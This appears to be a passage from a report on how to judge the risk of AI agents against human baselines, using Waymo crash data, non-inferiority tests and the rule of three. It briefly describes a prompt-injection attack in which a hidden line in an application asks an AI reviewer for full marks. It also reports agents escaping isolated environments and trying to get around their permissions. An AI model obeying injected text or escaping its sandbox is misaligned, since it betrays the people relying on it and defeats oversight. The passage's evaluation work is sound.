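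The institute also had to account for uneven reporting. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people report only about half of all crashes. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, only 22% were of a kind that a person would report. Counting all 736 would have made the total more than four times too high. Comparing an email agent with a clerk raises a similar problem, because software can log every message the agent deletes, while the clerk may never notice that she deleted the wrong one.

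A list of crashes can show which kinds are common even if it doesn't record miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless crashes as of the human ones. This doesn't show that driverless cars crash less often. For example, if an agent and a group of clerks handle the same amount of mail, and mistaken deletions are 8 of the agent's 10 incidents and 40 of the clerks' 100, the share is twice as high for the agent even though it made a fifth as many mistaken deletions.

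Comparing severity can mislead too. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. But about half of the driverless cars had no passenger. Leaving out the crashes with empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44% and removes about 42% of the gap. An empty car is an advantage for a city that wants fewer injuries, but it isn't evidence of better driving. If a company tried out an agent on mailboxes with nothing valuable in them, the agent would look harmless for the same reason.

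### How Waymo's record compares with human drivers'

Waymo takes its human baseline from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) matched vehicles, roads and places in this way in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles.

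Waymo then adjusts for where in a city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair baseline is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A Waymo rate of 3.5 would then be worse than the city's average but better than the rate for people driving in the same places.

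To match severity, Waymo compares crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which both sides record more reliably than dents. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Fewer crashes in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
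| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The largest percentage reduction applies to the smallest number of crashes, which is another reason to state differences in absolute terms, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Percentages alone don't show that the 82% reduction in injury crashes represents fifteen times as many prevented crashes as the 95% reduction in serious ones.

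Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury-crash rate upward because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 82% with this adjustment and about 74% without it, so the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on the adjustment. Waymo has a commercial interest in these figures, but it publishes the data behind them, and the insurance institute's separate analysis of about 50 million miles found 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that people would normally report to the police, the institute found a smaller reduction of 68%. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

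Streetsblog (2026), a website about city transport, calls the human baseline for self-driving cars "way too low". The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a comparison with it is less useful to a careful driver than to a city. Waymo uses a model of an alert and sober driver in other tests, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while alert and sober. It also can't compare its cars with human taxi drivers, for lack of public data.

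The average human drives an older car than Waymo's, but this explains very little of why Waymo has fewer insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, it had 86% and 90% fewer.

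The comparison also doesn't extend to conditions in which Waymo hasn't driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars stay on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. None of the cities gets much snow. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

The result is strong despite these limits, and nobody has a comparable one for email agents. A similar study would need a count of the messages agents handle, a definition of serious harm that applies to both agents and people, and a record of how often people make the same mistakes with similar mail.

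### No worse by more than a stated margin

An agent and a group of clerks will rarely have the same error rate, and some of the difference will be due to luck. The usual statistical test measures how surprising the results would be if both were equally safe. Failing to find a significant difference is poor evidence that the agent is "no worse", because a small enough trial will almost never find one. A seller could test the agent on twenty messages, find no significant difference, and claim it is as safe as a clerk.

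Medical researchers who want to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one use a non-inferiority test instead. They start from the assumption that the new drug is worse by more than a stated margin, and the data have to rule this out. For an agent, the steps are:

1. Before the trial, choose the largest acceptable increase in the error rate, δ.
2. Measure both error rates and subtract the baseline's from the agent's to get Δ.
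3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for Δ.
4. Pass the agent only if the top of the interval is below δ.

Suppose the clerks make 20 serious mistakes in 10,000 messages and the agent makes 22 in another 10,000. The difference is 2 per 10,000, with an interval from about 11 fewer to 15 more. The agent passes if the margin is 20 per 10,000 and fails if it is 10. Failing here means only that the trial was too small to rule out an increase of more than 10 per 10,000, and doesn't show that the agent is worse.

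Someone who picks the margin after seeing the results can pick one that gives the conclusion they want. The margin should depend on how much harm an extra mistake would do and how much benefit the agent provides.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a test of this kind for its comparison of bid reviewers but applies it to the wrong number. It compares its 5% margin with the AI pair's own inconsistency rate of 2.8%, when it should have used the difference between the two pairs, −0.2 percentage points. If the two sets of 200 results are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −3.5 to +3.1 points, so the AI pair would have passed the correct test too.

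But a margin of 5 points is very generous. The human pair was inconsistent in 3% of cases, so an AI pair could pass while being inconsistent in almost 8%, more than two and a half times as many. With a margin of 1 point, the AI pair would have needed about 2,200 cases to pass, even if it was exactly as consistent as the human pair.

### Thirty thousand tasks without a disaster

In a trial of rare disasters, the count will often be zero. If each task has a chance p of a disaster and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a given p at 95% confidence requires this chance to be no more than 5%:

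(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is called the rule of three, and it also gives the 3/n limit for tests of human assistants. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without an event, which would take 600 days for an agent that handles 50 messages a day. If one event occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 tasks.

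Six hundred mailboxes could supply 30,000 tasks in a day. But copies of one model can fail together, so the results wouldn't be independent. A one-day trial also can't include next month's scams or the next version of the model.

A clean record of 30,000 tasks is also weak evidence about very costly disasters. It barely rules out disaster rates above 1 in 10,000. If a disaster costs $1 million, that rate means an average loss of $100 per task, which is more than most people would pay to have an email answered. Lowering the limit to one cent per task would take 300 million tasks without a disaster, and the maker would have replaced the model many times by then. Attackers might also leave agents alone until the agents control something worth stealing, so a year without attacks provides little evidence about the next one.

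Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271 million miles, which is still too few to compare their death rate reliably with that of human drivers. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so roughly three deaths would be expected if humans had driven that distance. There is plenty of evidence about injuries, however.

Aviation regulators set a far stricter limit. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray, Barrett and colleagues convert this to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). By the rule of three, confirming this rate directly would take about 342,000 aircraft-years without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from how often parts fail and what backups exist. Jackson, Raman and colleagues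 point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that such methods assume people can identify in advance how a system might fail, so they are a poor fit for language models without major changes.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A deleted contract is easy to recognise as a mistake once someone finds it, but it is harder to say whether a bid deserved a 3 or a 4. Chen and colleagues give four reasons why the right answer may be missing. It may be unknowable, such as what a defendant would have done if a judge had released him. It may come years too late, as when a supplier turns out to be a fraud. It may cost too much to find out, or an organisation may not want anyone to check its reviewers.

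The MARIA method compares systems on properties an analyst can measure. These include predictability, which is whether a system gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, and capability, which includes test scores, speed and agreement with human reviewers. The analyst can also have the systems play games against each other, such as one in which each tries to persuade the other. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. If neither system ranks above the other, the analyst reports that they can't be ranked, because averaging the measures would hide the conflict between them.

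Chen and colleagues tried the first two of MARIA's four phases on an organisation that has two people score each application and calls in a third if they disagree too much. An AI model replaced one reviewer and scored every application ten times. It was consistent, though slightly more sensitive than people to changes in wording. A person and the AI agreed less often than two people did, and there were signs that the AI's scores might favour large suppliers. The paper gives no figures for these findings, so readers can't tell how large the differences were.

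The trial assumed that the risk from two human reviewers is tolerable, that the AI hasn't learned to copy their past decisions, and that it adds no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards. The last assumption covers much of what critics of AI agents dispute. Chen and colleagues themselves list prompt injection as a new weakness of the AI reviewer. An applicant could hide a line in the application asking for full marks, and the AI might then give full marks ten times out of ten, which would count as perfect consistency.

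The bid-scoring study makes this comparison more formally, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When there is no right answer to check against, the study's safety-case pattern subtracts the risk of two humans working together from the risk of a human working with an AI. The analyst must justify the human pair as a baseline, give both pairs the same work, and look for other explanations of any difference. The AI was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and it worked from the bids and the scoring rules. The developers didn't train it on past decisions, because it could then have agreed with people just by imitating them.

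The choice of two human reviewers as the baseline was not justified, on the grounds that procurement rules already accept it. This assumes that a practice the rules accept is a suitable baseline. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, so a lower rate of disagreement is only indirect evidence of better decisions.

### Estimating a risk from its parts

Another way to estimate a rare harm is to break it into steps that are easier to judge. For attacks by criminals who use AI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues multiply four factors:

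risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

One way to measure the difference is to estimate each risk factor without AI, using past incidents, and then ask experts how it would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 attackers each try 10 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and do $50,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. If AI raises the numbers to 120 attackers, 15 attempts each and a 1.5% success rate, with the same damage per success, the expected damage rises to $1.35 million. The marginal risk is the $850,000 difference, although no single factor rose by more than half.

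In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated that the AI available at the time added risk in seven. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine experts they consulted on one scenario disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and AI models standing in for experts often gave lower estimates. For now, such a risk model is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is still no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the European Union's code of practice asks companies to use state-of-the-art methods.

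The subtraction is less useful for loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond what the people responsible for it can correct or stop. Murray, Barrett and colleagues remark in passing that these scenarios have no baseline. OpenAI's agents escaped from isolated environments before they broke into Hugging Face, and there is no record of email clients escaping in this way. Setting the baseline to zero makes the marginal risk equal to the absolute risk, so the comparison cancels none of the unknowns.

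A company can still compare agents with each other. It could run each agent 1,000 times, in a well-sealed environment, on a task the agent can't complete within its permissions, and count the runs in which the agent tries to get around them. If an agent never tries in those runs, its true rate could still be up to about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three.
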